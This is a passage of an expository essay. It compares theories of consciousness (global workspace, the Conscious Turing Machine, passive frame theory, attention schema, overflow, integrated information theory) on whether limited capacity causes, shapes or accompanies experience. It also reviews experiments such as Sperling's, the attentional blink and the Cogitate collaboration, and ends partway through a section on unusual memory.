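Wolfram limits his claim to human-like consciousness. Since there are other ways to exploit pockets of reducibility, he expects other, non-sequential ways of "experiencing the universe", though people might be unable to recognise them. His later claim about removing the limit is therefore weaker than it sounds, because if non-sequential experience is possible, a mind without the limit might lose only our kind of experience. He acknowledges that he had not yet compared his ideas with existing philosophy. Several older theories gave limited capacity a role in consciousness and describe its mechanism in more detail.

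### Cause, content and accompaniment

Limited capacity could relate to experience in three ways. We can tell them apart by imagining a human brain whose bottleneck passes a thousand items at a time instead of a few, with nothing else changed.

- If the limit *causes* experience, the person would stop having any.
- If the limit *shapes the content* of experience, the person would still have experience, but it would contain more or would no longer form a single sequence.
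- If the limit merely *accompanies* experience, the experience would stay the same. Only what the person could report and do would change.

"Cause" here includes the view that experience is the operation of a limited stage. Wolfram's two essays claim that limited capacity causes human-like consciousness, but his arguments mostly concern the content of experience, because they explain why there is one thread of experience and not many.

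### The global workspace

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988. He pictured the brain as a large collection of specialised processes, such as recognising faces or planning hand movements, which run in parallel and unconsciously. These processes share a workspace with a small capacity. Items compete to enter it, and the workspace broadcasts the winner to all the processes at once. Suppose someone absorbed in a book smells smoke. Once the smell wins, it is available to all the other processes, so the person can remember the pan on the stove, call out and get up.

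Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and colleagues have worked out since 1998 how neurons might implement a global workspace. Neurons with long axons connect distant parts of the cortex, especially in the frontal and parietal lobes. If a signal is strong enough and receives attention, it excites these neurons and they amplify it in return, until activity suddenly spreads across much of the cortex. Dehaene calls this *ignition*. The same network inhibits rival signals, so usually only one item gets through at a time. Dehaene and Lionel Naccache suggested in 2001 that a signal has to last about a tenth of a second to enter the workspace.

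The wiring problem that limits large brains also makes a shared stage useful. If each of a thousand processes has one line to the stage and one line back, 2,000 lines are enough, instead of the 999,000 needed to link every process directly to every other. The disadvantage is that the stage can carry only one message at a time. On this reasoning, the bottleneck is a consequence of letting any part of the brain communicate with any other through a shared stage.

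In the theory itself, broadcasting makes an item conscious. *Theoretical Models of Consciousness*, a review of the field, quotes Dehaene and Changeux's view that "the availability of information is what we subjectively experience in a conscious state". So if a workspace could broadcast a thousand items at once, all of them would be conscious. The limit therefore shapes the content of experience but does not cause experience. A defender of the claim that limited capacity causes experience could answer that broadcasting works only if all the processes respond to the same thing, which would be impossible with a thousand competing messages. But then experience would depend on coordination, and limited capacity would matter only as a way to achieve it.

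Whether availability is the same thing as experience is a separate dispute. According to *A neuroscientific hypothesis on the physical nature of consciousness*, most theories that treat consciousness as a form of information do not specify how the information comes to be felt, or why only from a first-person perspective. Dehaene expects this problem to disappear as scientists explain more of what the workspace does. Someone who doubts this can still accept global workspace theory as an account of access.

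### The Conscious Turing Machine

The computer scientists Manuel Blum and Lenore Blum turned Baars's theory into a formal model in *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Consciousness* (2020). Their Conscious Turing Machine has a huge number of processors, which together form its long-term memory, and a short-term memory that can hold only one *chunk*, a short message with numbers that determine its importance. At each tick of a clock, every processor submits a chunk.

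The chunks then compete in a knockout tournament. Chance decides each match, with odds in proportion to importance, and the winner goes forward with the combined importance of both. Suppose there are four chunks, with importances of 3, 1, 2 and 2. In the first match, the chunk with 3 beats the chunk with 1 three times out of four, and it enters the final with an importance of 4. The winner of the other match also has 4, so each finalist has an even chance. The probability that the first chunk wins the tournament is

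3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8

which is exactly its share of the total importance of 8. The same rule holds however the matches are arranged, so no processor gains from its position. Even with ten million processors, the tournament needs only 24 rounds. The winning chunk enters short-term memory, which broadcasts it to every processor.

The Blums define the machine's conscious content as the chunk in short-term memory, and say the machine is consciously aware of it when all the processors receive the broadcast. They argue that the feeling of consciousness arises because all the processors receive the same content, including those "particularly responsible for consciousness", such as the processors that handle inner speech and maintain a model of the world that includes the machine itself.

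The model shows exactly how a bottleneck can coordinate millions of processes without a central controller. It doesn't show that the bottleneck causes experience, because the Blums decide by definition what counts as conscious. They chose a limit of one chunk to keep the model as simple as possible, although people can hold several items at once. If the model had room for five chunks, the same definition would presumably make all five conscious, so the limit again affects the content of experience.

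Processors in the machine can also form direct links and exchange information without going through the tournament, much as a skill becomes automatic with practice. The Blums count this exchange as unconscious. Bypassing the bottleneck of short-term memory through such links would therefore let the machine do more without adding conscious content, whereas widening the short-term memory would add more such content.

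### Conflict over the muscles

Ezequiel Morsella, a psychologist at San Francisco State University, and his colleagues set out *passive frame theory* in 2016. On this theory, the brain contains many systems that prompt different actions but have to share the same skeletal muscles, the ones people can move voluntarily. For example, someone carrying a very hot dish to the table wants to let go but also wants to save dinner, and someone swimming underwater has an urge to breathe but needs to hold their breath. Morsella argues that conscious experience allows such systems to influence a single action together.

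His main evidence is that people feel some conflicts and not others. They feel the struggle to hold their breath, but not the opposing signals that control the width of their pupils, which act on a different kind of muscle. Conflicts between the senses can also go unnoticed. A ventriloquist's audience hears the puppet talking, even though the sound comes from somewhere other than the puppet's moving lips.

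The theory is "passive" because experience, in Morsella's view, makes no decisions. It resembles an interpreter who relays what each side says but takes no part in the argument. Everything a person is conscious of at a given moment makes up a "frame", including things irrelevant to the decision, such as a tune stuck in the head. The systems that control action receive the whole frame, and unconscious processes then determine which action is taken.

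Of the theories considered here, Morsella's comes closest to Wolfram's argument from the body, but it places the narrowing after experience. A frame can contain a great deal, and only the resulting action has to be single. The limit on action explains what experience is for, and so why animals might have evolved it, but experience would not necessarily stop if the limit were removed. If surgeons could give someone a second body to control, part of the original reason for having frames would disappear, but the brain circuits that produce them would still be there.

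Competition for muscles also does not always require experience. In the early twentieth century, the physiologist Charles Sherrington studied dogs whose spinal cords he had severed from their brains. Irritating the skin made a hind leg scratch, and a painful stimulus to the foot made the same leg pull back. When he applied both stimuli, the leg made only one of the movements, because one reflex suppressed the other. Hardly anyone believes that an isolated spinal cord is conscious. Morsella can reasonably reply that his theory concerns voluntary action, which has to take many more considerations into account, but then conflict over muscles is not enough by itself to require experience. The theory also does not explain why a brain could not resolve the more complicated conflicts without experience, and Morsella does not claim to know how neural activity produces it.

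### A simplified model of attention

Limited capacity plays a less direct role in the *attention schema theory* of Michael Graziano, a neuroscientist at Princeton. A brain can't process everything deeply, so signals compete and attention favours some of them. Graziano argues that the brain needs a model of its own attention to control it well, just as it uses a model of the body to control the arms. He calls this model the attention schema.

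The attention schema leaves out almost everything about how attention works, because a brain has no practical use for representing its billions of synapses or the inhibition between competing neurons. The schema instead represents attention as something inside the person that takes hold of an apple or a thought and makes it vivid. When people use this schema to describe themselves, they sincerely report an inner awareness with no physical properties. On Graziano's account, they are describing attention, but inaccurately, because the schema is so simplified.

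Graziano illustrates his approach with the story of a man who was certain that he had a squirrel in his head. A scientist has to explain only why the man is certain, not how a squirrel got in there. Graziano thinks consciousness should be explained the same way. In his view, the brain contains information that leads it to conclude that it has subjective experience, and once we have explained that information, there is nothing further to explain.

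The theory involves limits on the brain's capacity and on the detail of its model of attention. A brain with unlimited capacity would not need selective attention, and so would not need a model of it. A perfectly detailed model would describe neurons, and someone consulting it might never come to believe in an immaterial awareness. Both limits therefore help cause the *belief* that one has experience. If Graziano is right that nothing more needs explaining, the theory explains what causes consciousness. If experience is something more than the belief, the limits explain how people describe their experience but not why they have it.

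In Graziano's theory, simplification explains only part of why a system claims an inner life, and the rest depends on how its model represents attention. Many machines contain simplified models of their own operation, but no one expects those models to lead them to make such claims. A laptop's battery icon, for example, is a model of the battery that leaves out all the chemistry.

### Information lost on the way to words

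Ji, Elmoznino and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Richness and Ineffability for Phenomenally Conscious States*, ask why experience seems to contain more than anyone can say. The group, which includes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, measures this surplus with information theory. Let S be a person's experience and M the message in which they report it. The *richness* of the experience is its entropy H(S), the average number of bits needed to specify which experience the person is having. Its *ineffability* is the information that remains unknown to someone who has the message:

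H(S|M) = H(S) − I(S; M)

where I(S; M) is the information that the experience and the message share. As an invented example, suppose that someone can experience 1,024 equally likely shades of colour but has only eight colour words, each covering 128 shades. The experience has a richness of 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2^10. A word conveys 3 bits, because 8 is 2^3. The other 7 bits are ineffable.

According to the model, brain activity loses information even before a person speaks, because working memory settles into *attractors*. An attractor is a stable pattern of activity that nearby patterns move towards, as a marble rolls into the nearest hollow. Similarly, a Necker cube is a line drawing that can look like a cube seen from above or from below, and people switch abruptly between the two versions without ever seeing a mixture.

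Attractors can emerge from training. Ji and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment in which David Sussillo and Omri Barak trained an artificial network to store the latest signal, plus or minus, on each of three channels. The signals have 2^3 = 8 possible combinations, and the network developed an attractor for each.

Let X be the whole path of activity in working memory and A the attractor in which it ends. The path determines the attractor, but many paths end in the same one, so the attractor leaves some of the path's information out:

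H(A) = H(X) − H(X|A) < H(X)

Ji and colleagues connect this to global workspace theory. If only stable patterns last long enough for the brain to broadcast them, then speech and long-term memory receive A, not X. A verbal report that depends only on A cannot carry more information about the experience than A does, and may carry less.

The inequality compares two brain states, and linking it to experience requires another assumption. The model treats experience as a function of the path, so H(S) can be no greater than H(X), but it could be far smaller. Ji and colleagues suggest that momentary experience is richer than later recollection, but this follows only if experience includes details that disappear as activity settles. Their equations are equally compatible with the view that people experience only the attractor. Even then, experience would be partly ineffable, because words describe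 attractors coarsely. The sentence "I saw a fat cat" has 15 characters, so even with 256 possible characters it can carry at most 120 bits, and it omits the cat's colour, size and pose.

The model also covers communication between people. A listener can fill in much of what a message leaves out if their brain works like the speaker's. Ji and colleagues use Kolmogorov complexity to measure the difference between two brains as the length of the shortest program that turns a description of one into a description of the other. They prove that the maximum ineffability grows with this difference. This would help explain why a sighted person has trouble conveying red to someone blind from birth, even if both know all the relevant science.

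This supports the claim that limits shape the content of experience, especially how much of it people can remember and report. It does not explain why there is an experience to report. The same equations apply to a camera that takes detailed pictures and gives each a one-line caption. Ji and colleagues assume that experience arises from neural processes, and they acknowledge that their model may not settle every question about how it does. They think the model could also be useful to *illusionists*, who hold that consciousness is an illusion. A brain could estimate how much information it has lost and report that its experience goes beyond words, whether or not it has such an experience.

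### Experience outside the workspace

Ned Block rejects the idea that only items in the workspace are conscious. *Visual Attention Modulates Phenomenal Consciousness* quotes his view that "the capacity of phenomenology is greater than that of the workspace". He distinguishes information in the workspace from information that could enter it with attention. Someone looking at a crowd may be able to describe any one of a dozen faces but have room in working memory for only about four. Block thinks the person can experience all of them in some detail at once, so that experience *overflows* access. His best-known evidence comes from George Sperling's 1960 experiments with briefly flashed letters.

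If Block is right, experience occurs before the bottleneck, and the workspace's limited capacity accompanies experience without producing it. Widening the workspace would let the person report more of the faces but would not add to what they saw.

Michael Cohen and Daniel Dennett replied in 2011 with a thought experiment. A surgeon isolates the part of a patient's brain that processes colour, so that it works normally but sends nothing to any other area. Shown a red apple, the patient sincerely says that they see no colour. A theory that locates the experience of colour entirely in that area implies that the patient experiences red anyway. Cohen and Dennett object that no experiment could confirm this, because it contradicts everything the patient says and does.

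This is a serious problem for experience that is completely cut off from report. It is less damaging to Block's view of the crowd, since the person could have reported any one of the faces. Opponents of overflow propose instead that people experience only a few faces in detail, get a general impression of the rest, and assume they saw all the detail because they find it wherever they look.

According to *Theoretical Models of Consciousness*, Claire Sergent and Naccache propose that scientists may define a representation as non-conscious if a person does not report it even when asked. This rule is practical in the laboratory, but it excludes by definition any experience that someone has and cannot report. Whether experiments can separate experience from access is still contested, according to *From structure to experience*.

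Victor Lamme, a neuroscientist at the University of Amsterdam, has proposed a mechanism that fits Block's view. When a picture reaches the eye, signals first sweep forward through the visual areas, and within about a tenth of a second they can reach the areas that control movement. Lamme argues that this sweep is unconscious, even when it influences what a person does. Experience begins when later visual areas send signals back to earlier ones, which he calls *recurrent processing*. If the exchange spreads to the frontal and parietal areas, the person can also report what they see. If it stays within the visual areas, he thinks, the person still has the experience but not access to it.

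Attention and the workspace therefore determine which experiences a person can report, as in Block's account. Lamme's theory has its own difficulty because feedback is very common. Sussillo and Barak's small network has feedback connections and stable memory states, but few people would call it conscious. If feedback causes experience in the visual cortex, the theory needs a further condition for consciousness, such as a certain scale or type of processing.

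### Integrated information theory

Giulio Tononi's *integrated information theory*, first presented in 2004, departs furthest from Wolfram. Tononi begins with the nature of experience and asks what a physical system must be like to have it. *A Theory of Consciousness from a Theoretical Computer Science Perspective* (2021), a later paper on the Conscious Turing Machine, quotes the neuroscientist Christof Koch's version of these starting points: every experience "exists for itself, is structured, informative, integrated and definite". "Definite" means that an experience contains certain things and excludes others, so it has a boundary. None of the five properties requires a small capacity.

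Tononi illustrates the theory with a camera. A sensor with a million light detectors, each either on or off, has 2^1,000,000 possible states, which is an enormous amount of information. But the detectors don't affect one another, so if the sensor were cut in half, each half would work exactly as before. The camera therefore has no *integrated* information, and on this theory it has no experience as a whole.

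The amount of integrated information in a system, written Φ (phi), measures how much the system's parts affect one another as a whole. Φ is calculated by finding the cut that least changes how the system affects itself, and measuring that change. A system therefore has a high Φ only if every possible cut would greatly change how it affects itself.

If two large networks exchange very little information through a bottleneck, cutting the connection changes little, so together they have a low Φ. Each network may have a higher Φ by itself, in which case the theory implies that each is a separate conscious system and the pair is not. A narrow enough channel between parts of a brain would therefore prevent a unified experience rather than cause one.

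A bottleneck between the conscious part of the brain and the muscles lies outside the system whose Φ matters, so widening it would make no direct difference to experience. Tononi agrees with Wolfram that consciousness requires integration, but not that it requires a stream of decisions. On his theory, a brain could be conscious while deciding nothing, and the limits on action and report that psychologists have measured only accompany experience.

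The theory offers an explanation for why damage to the cerebellum affects consciousness so little, even though it contains most of the brain's neurons. Its circuits form many modules that work largely independently, so the cerebellum should have a low Φ. But nobody can calculate Φ for a real brain. Even a roundworm's 302 neurons can be divided into two groups in about 4 × 10^90 ways.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson also objected in 2014 that a large enough grid of simple logic gates could have a higher Φ than a human brain, even if it did nothing anyone would call intelligent. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious. Aaronson thought this implication refuted the theory, because nothing in the grid's behavior suggests experience. His objection also shows why workspace theories link experience so closely to access. Without that link, theorists would have very little evidence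 about which systems have experience.

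## Experiments on whether consciousness depends on the bottleneck

Psychologists can show people more items than the bottleneck can pass and find out what they saw, though they can't widen the bottleneck itself and ask what has changed. If experience depends on the bottleneck, people should not see the items that fail to get through, but if experience comes earlier, they should see more than they can report. There is evidence for both predictions, but it is hard to tell whether any of it concerns experience or only access.

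### The attentional blink

In a typical experiment, letters appear one after another in the same place, about ten per second, and the viewer looks for two targets, such as two digits. People usually find the first but often miss the second if it follows within about half a second, although they usually see it if it comes immediately after the first. They also see the second target easily when they can ignore the first. Jane Raymond, Kimron Shapiro and Karen Arnell named this lapse the *attentional blink* in 1992. Grassi and colleagues repeated the original study twice in 2020. *Temporary suppression of visual processing in an RSVP task*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists the outcome as mixed. The blink was about as large and as long as in the original, but its timing and people's overall accuracy differed.

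The brain still partly processes a missed target. In 1996 Steven Luck and colleagues found that words people could not report still produced a normal N400, an electrical response that depends on whether a word's meaning fits its context. But *The N400 component reflecting semantic and repetition priming of visual scenes* found that the attentional blink suppresses this response to pictures of scenes. It also describes a dual-task experiment by Lien and colleagues in which the N400 to a word was weaker and later when the word closely followed a tone. It is therefore unsettled how much meaning the brain extracts before the bottleneck.

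According to global workspace theory, the blink happens because the second target has to wait while the first occupies the workspace. The second target's trace in the visual system may fade before the workspace is free. If the trace survives, the person responds late, which would explain the delay in dual tasks. In lecture slides from March, Dehaene (2026) predicts that when two tasks overlap, only the late part of the brain's response to the second target should be delayed or collapse.

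In *A shared cortical bottleneck underlying Attentional Blink and Psychological Refractory Period*, Marti, Sigman and Dehaene (2012) tested this by producing both effects with the same stimuli. People watched a stream of 13 letters, ten per second, and heard a high or low tone with the third letter. The target, a Y or a Z, came 100, 200, 400 or 900 milliseconds after the tone, and on some trials there was no target. People had to press a key for the tone as fast as they could, and then another for the letter. The researchers counted a target as blinked if people did not respond to it.

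The same stimuli sometimes led to a late response and sometimes to no response. Shortening the gap between tone and target from 200 to 100 milliseconds delayed the response to the target by about another 100 milliseconds, as if that response had to wait for the tone task to finish. People also missed more targets when they had been slow to respond to the tone, except at the longest gap.

Meanwhile, the researchers used magnetoencephalography (MEG) to record the magnetic fields that brain activity produces outside the head. The brain's responses about 270 and 350 milliseconds after the target were similar whether people saw it or missed it, and their timing did not depend on how busy people were with the tone. The responses at about 430 and 550 milliseconds, which involved parietal and frontal areas, came later when people responded late and were much weaker when people missed the target.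 Marti and colleagues concluded that the delays and the misses arise at the same late stage.

The MEG results come from only ten people, because the researchers excluded six of the 22 participants for rarely missing a target and another six for technical reasons. A more basic problem is that people chose and pressed a key only when they saw the target, so the late frontal activity could reflect choosing a response rather than seeing. Someone who saw the letter but forgot it while dealing with the tone would also count as having missed it.

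The shared stage may also be less strictly serial than this account suggests. A later MEG study, *Time-Resolved Decoding of Two Processing Chains during Dual-Task Interference*, found that the brain processes for two tasks can run in parallel for several hundred milliseconds. After about 500 milliseconds they interfere, and the first task's processes become shorter while the second's become longer or start later.

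### More letters than people can name

People who glimpse a grid of letters often insist that they saw more than they can name. Sperling (1960) tested this in *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations*. He flashed letters for 50 milliseconds to five trained observers. When they had to write down every letter, they got about 4.3 right on average, whether the grid had five or twelve. Exposures ten times as long made little difference.

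He then asked for only one row. A high, middle or low tone, sounded just after the flash, told observers which of three rows to report. Because they could not know in advance which row it would be, their score on that row was a fair sample of what they had available from the whole grid. The calculation for a grid of three rows, each containing two letters and two numbers, is:

- With the tone immediately after the flash, observers got about 3.03 of the 4 symbols right. Multiplying by three rows gives 9.1 available symbols.
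- With the tone one second later, they got 38% right, or about 1.5 of 4. Multiplying by three gives 4.6, close to the 4.3 they could report without a tone.

About 41 bits of information were available just after the flash, while a full report conveyed about 19. Sperling thought the extra information came from a visual image that outlasted the flash and faded within a second. In support of this, observers said the letters still looked readable when a tone came 150 milliseconds after the flash.

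The experiment shows that people briefly have information about far more items than they can report. Block accepts the observers' reports and concludes that they experienced nearly all the letters in detail. On the opposing view, most of the letters were in an unconscious store, and the tone brought one row into experience. In 2009 Vincent de Gardelle, Jérôme Sackur and Sid Kouider found some support for the opposing view when they put letter-like shapes among the letters. People often mistook the shapes in unattended rows for real letters, so an impression of seeing a full grid of letters can be partly wrong.

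Rogier Landman, Henk Spekreijse and Victor Lamme found that the surplus can last longer than a fading image. In *Large capacity storage of integrated objects before change blindness* (2003), people saw a set of rectangles, then a grey screen for 1.6 seconds, then the rectangles again, and had to say whether one had changed orientation. A cue showing where the change might occur improved their performance if it came at any point during the grey interval, but not if it came after the second picture had appeared.

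According to Block's 2007 account of the experiment, people could keep track of about four out of eight rectangles without the early cue, and between six and seven with it. Psychologists infer such numbers from accuracy. Someone who remembers four of the eight will know the answer on half the trials and guess correctly on half of the rest, for an accuracy of 75%. Remembering 6.5 would give about 91%.

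In a follow-up, Sligte, Scholte and Lamme (2008) distinguished three stores. The first holds an after-image that fades quickly. The second lasts longer and holds more than ordinary working memory, but a new pattern in the same place overwrites it, which explains why a cue stops helping once the second picture appears. The third is ordinary working memory, which holds about four objects.

Lamme regards the large, fragile store as evidence that people experience more than they can report. But people look at a grey screen during the interval and presumably no longer see the rectangles. If so, the store can contain information about rectangles that people are not experiencing, and retrieving it later does not show that they had experienced every rectangle in detail.

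### Removing colour from the edge of vision

Michael Cohen joined Dennett in arguing against the idea of experiences that no one can report, and later tested whether vision is as rich as it seems. In *The limits of color awareness during active, real-world vision* (2020), he, Thomas Botch and Caroline Robertson let people look around lifelike scenes in a virtual-reality headset that tracked their eyes. The software kept colour around the point where each person was looking and gradually removed it from the rest of the scene.

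Many people did not notice the missing colour. *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?*, a review of this research, reports that some remained unaware even when less than 5% of the display was in colour. Cohen and colleagues themselves report that this was true of almost a third of the people in the most extreme condition. In a second experiment, people deliberately attended to the edges of the scene and still did not notice when much of it had lost its colour.

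Most people would have predicted that they would notice the missing colour, so their beliefs about their own vision are partly wrong. The experiment's implications for experience depend on how the colourless regions looked to them, and there are at least three possibilities. The edges may have looked grey without anyone remarking on it. The brain may have filled in the missing colour from memory, in which case people were wrong about the scene but their experience was as colourful as they said. Or they may have had no definite experience of colour there and assumed that the scene was colourful. Only the last possibility means that experience is less detailed than it seems.

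*What is visible across the visual field?* (Haun, 2021) used a model of human sensitivity to colour and contrast to estimate how much visual information remains away from the point of gaze. Apart from a loss of fine detail, it found no large qualitative difference in colourfulness or sharpness between the centre and the edges. The visual system can therefore represent colour when it is present at the edge of a scene, so the eye's limitations don't settle whether people consciously see it.

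People may also miss a change because the judgement is difficult rather than because their perception is sparse. Rosenholtz (2020), in *Demystifying visual awareness*, argues that peripheral vision retains much useful information but loses exactly what many laboratory tasks require, and that some tasks demand decisions too complex for people to make. Others suggest that the brain stores summaries of the outer scene, which *Color diversity judgments in peripheral vision* describes as keeping the gist and discarding the details. Someone who experiences a summary would still see something in every part of the scene, though without full detail.

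### Why a report cannot settle it

To report something, a person has to select it, remember it briefly and turn it into words or key presses. Every report therefore passes through the bottleneck, so these experiments, which all rely on reports, cannot by themselves show what people experience outside it.

Sperling's experiment scored only what observers reported, so it can't show how many of the twelve symbols they experienced. One observer might experience all twelve but forget most of them before writing them down. Another might experience about four and hold the rest in an unconscious store that the tone could draw on. Despite this difference in experience, both would name about four symbols without a tone, do well on a single row with an immediate tone, and do badly with a late one. The attentional blink is ambiguous in the same way, because someone who never saw the second target and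 someone who saw it and instantly forgot it will both say that it wasn't there.

Asking observers to describe their experience helps only a little, because the description also has to pass through the bottleneck. Reporting also changes how well people perform. When Sperling showed observers two rows of four letters, they got 90% of the requested row right if they had to write only that row, but 69% if they knew they would also have to write the other row afterwards.

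People also fail to notice some effects of the bottleneck. *Temporal attention causes systematic biases in visual confidence* found that the blink delays people's selection of items from a stream, but that their confidence does not reflect this delay. The paper notes that people in dual tasks similarly do not notice how long their second response was delayed. People's reports about the timing of their own experience are therefore weak evidence.

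Block has proposed an indirect test. Scientists would first identify the brain activity that occurs in clear cases, where people see something and say so, and then look for the same activity in cases without a report. If it also occurred for all twelve of Sperling's symbols, the simplest explanation might be that people experienced all twelve. But in every clear case the person also has access to what they see, so scientists cannot tell from these cases whether access is part of what makes an experience conscious or just usually accompanies it.

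### Removing the need to report

*No-report* methods try to separate seeing from the tasks that usually follow it. In 2014 Stefan Frässle and colleagues showed people a different moving pattern in each eye. This causes *binocular rivalry*, in which people see one pattern for a few seconds and then the other, although the patterns stay the same. People in these experiments usually press a button at each switch. Frässle's team instead inferred what people were seeing from pupil size and from small reflexive eye movements, which follow the motion of whichever pattern the person is seeing.

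When people pressed buttons to report the switches, rivalry produced more frontal activity than a film in which the patterns really alternated. That frontal difference disappeared when people only watched, while differences in visual and parietal areas remained. Much of the frontal activity in earlier rivalry experiments may therefore have come from monitoring and reporting the switches. We should also be cautious about the late frontal activity that Marti and colleagues found, for the same reason.

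The frontal lobes may still play a part in seeing. In 2022 Vishal Kapoor and colleagues recorded directly from neurons in the prefrontal cortex of macaques during rivalry. They could tell from the neurons' activity which pattern the animal was probably seeing, even though it gave no report. Brain scans average over so many neurons that they can miss such signals.

No-report methods still depend indirectly on reports, because researchers trust the eye movements only after checking that they match what people say. The eyes might also reflexively follow a pattern that the person is not experiencing. Block, who would welcome evidence against the workspace, pointed out in 2019 that people who don't have to report what they see may still think about it, which would bring it into the workspace anyway. These methods can remove brain activity due to pressing buttons, but they cannot guarantee that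 an experience occurred without access.

### The Cogitate test

The Cogitate Consortium ran the largest experiment to reduce the role of reports. It brought together supporters of global workspace theory, supporters of integrated information theory and researchers who favoured neither. They agreed in advance what each theory predicted and what would count as failure, and published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023). Researchers without a stake in either theory collected and analysed the data.

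*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports the results from 256 participants. Of these, 120 had functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which locates activity precisely but tracks it slowly. Another 102 had magnetoencephalography (MEG), which tracks activity much faster but locates it less precisely. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls, which record with precise timing and location but only where doctors have placed them.

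All participants saw faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, one at a time, for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They looked out for two specific items, such as one face and one object. In that case, the letters and letter-like shapes were irrelevant to the task, although people could see them clearly. The direction an item faced was always irrelevant. This design let the researchers look for brain activity related to seeing an item that people had no need to report.

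| Question | Workspace theory's prediction | Integrated information theory's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which areas carry information about what people see? | The prefrontal cortex, for both category and orientation | The back of the cortex, with no extra information from the prefrontal cortex | Both carried category, but only the back reliably carried orientation. Prefrontal signals added nothing |
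| What happens while an item stays in view? | A short prefrontal burst when it appears and another when it disappears | Activity at the back for as long as it lasts | A prefrontal burst only at the start. Information at the back lasted for category but not orientation |
| Which areas synchronise? | Prefrontal and category-selective areas, briefly | Early visual and category-selective areas, throughout | No sustained synchrony at the back. The planned measure found no prefrontal synchrony in the predicted form, but an exploratory one found brief links |

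Workspace theory's prediction failed most clearly when an item disappeared. The experience changed, so the workspace should have updated, but none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pair of bursts, one when the item appeared and one when it disappeared. Poor sensitivity is an unlikely explanation, because 123 of those electrodes responded when an item appeared and the same analysis found paired bursts in visual areas. A later exploratory analysis found one prefrontal electrode with both bursts, but they came earlier than the theory had predicted.

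Integrated information theory failed most directly in its prediction about synchrony. The theory holds that the connections within a network determine what a person experiences, so synchrony at the back of the cortex should have lasted as long as the item was in view, but the researchers found only brief synchrony. This failure is somewhat easier to excuse, because the main intracranial analysis of connections had only 12 electrodes in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

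The results on orientation matter most for the bottleneck. Using intracranial recordings from the back of the cortex, Ferrante and colleagues could tell with about 95% accuracy which way a face was pointing. They found no orientation information in the prefrontal cortex with the same method, and only a weak trace with MEG, which may have leaked in from other regions. They could still tell faces from objects in the prefrontal cortex with about 70% accuracy, even when neither mattered to the task. They suggest that the prefrontal cortex may broadcast only some of what people see, such as abstract categories.

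If people experienced the orientation of every face, and the workspace depends on the prefrontal cortex, this result fits Block's view that people experience more than the workspace holds. Workspace theorists can reply that the workspace also includes parietal and higher visual areas, and that the recordings did not measure single neurons, which might carry finer information. It is also uncertain whether people always experienced the orientation. A surprise memory test in a separate experiment confirmed that people were conscious of the irrelevant items, but a memory test is a form of report.

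The experiment did not test whether limited capacity produces consciousness, because each item appeared alone and in plain view, with nothing competing for the workspace. The consortium tested where the two theories locate consciousness in the brain, not their central principles. A theorist could therefore give up a claim about the prefrontal cortex and keep the idea of a limited workspace that broadcasts to other processes.

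After the consortium announced its first results in June 2023, but before the paper appeared, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They objected to news coverage that treated it as a leading theory that had passed a serious test. Other scientists criticised the letter's language. The published paper did not name a winner. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* judges that neither theory's central prediction was fully confirmed and notes that workspace theorists have since published their own reading of the data. A defender of the workspace could argue that people had no reason to attend to an item's disappearance and so may not have consciously registered it at that moment. That is possible, but the theory's proponents had agreed to the prediction.

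Outside groups can check such readings because the consortium has released recordings, including those described in *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception*. In February 2026, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues published a plan for the next tests of both theories, in non-human primates and mice, as *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. In animals, researchers can record from single neurons in many more brain areas than they can in patients. But a mouse can't describe what it sees, so researchers have to infer its experience from trained responses or reflexes.

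## People whose filtering or unity is altered

Some people forget unusually little, some notice things that others ignore, and some have had the connection between the two halves of their brain cut. Psychedelic drugs also seem to loosen the brain's filtering for a few hours. Each case alters only part of the process that narrows sensory input down to action, but together they provide some evidence about whether looser filtering makes people more capable, and whether experience fades or divides when the brain's filtering or unity is disturbed.

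### S., who remembered in pictures

Solomon Shereshevsky was a Moscow newspaper reporter who never took notes when his editor gave out the day's assignments. The editor suggested that he have his memory tested, and in July 1926 Shereshevsky met the psychologist Alexander Luria, whose 1968 book made him famous as "S." *Solomon V. Shereshevsky* (Mecacci, 2013) reports that he took memory tests for over thirty years.

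Luria, in *The Making of Mind*, reports that he could find no limit to how much his subject S. could remember or for how long. S. turned every word into a picture, often with a taste, a texture or a sound. To memorise a list, he placed the pictures along an imaginary street, then walked down it in either direction and read them off. When he could picture all the data in a problem, he solved it faster than most people, and he noticed contradictions that writers had missed in their own stories.

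His mental pictures also made it harder for S. to understand what he read and heard. When he read that a man was leaning against a tree, he saw a wood with a big linden. The sentence then said the man was peering into a shop window, so S. had to move the scene to a street. If someone read to him quickly, the pictures collided. He struggled with abstract words like "infinity" and "nothing" because he could understand only what he could picture. Luria's 1968 book describes a table of digits that began 1234, 2345, 3456. S. memorised it by his usual method without noticing or needing the pattern, a pocket of reducibility that would have let him replace the whole table with one short rule.

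Luria thought S.'s memory caused these difficulties, but the vivid imagery may have caused them instead. S. may also have filtered more than the legend suggests. A forum post, *The Mystery of Solomon Shereshevsky*, quotes the journalist Reed Johnson, who interviewed S.'s nephew. The nephew said his uncle could forget things he had not tried to memorise, and that he trained for hours a day for his performances. If so, S. chose what to store, much like competitors in memory sports, who take in fewer than 20 bits per second. The evidence is also limited to one man and comes mainly from one psychologist's observations of him.

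### People who remember almost every day

Studies of *highly superior autobiographical memory* (HSAM) have larger samples. In 2006 researchers described AJ, a woman who had written to them about her "non-stop, uncontrollable and totally exhausting" remembering. *Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)* (Talbot, Convertino and colleagues, 2024), a review of 20 studies, reports that scientists have since identified almost a hundred people like her. Given a date from decades ago, people with HSAM can usually name the day of the week and describe what they did. About 97% of the details that researchers can check are correct.

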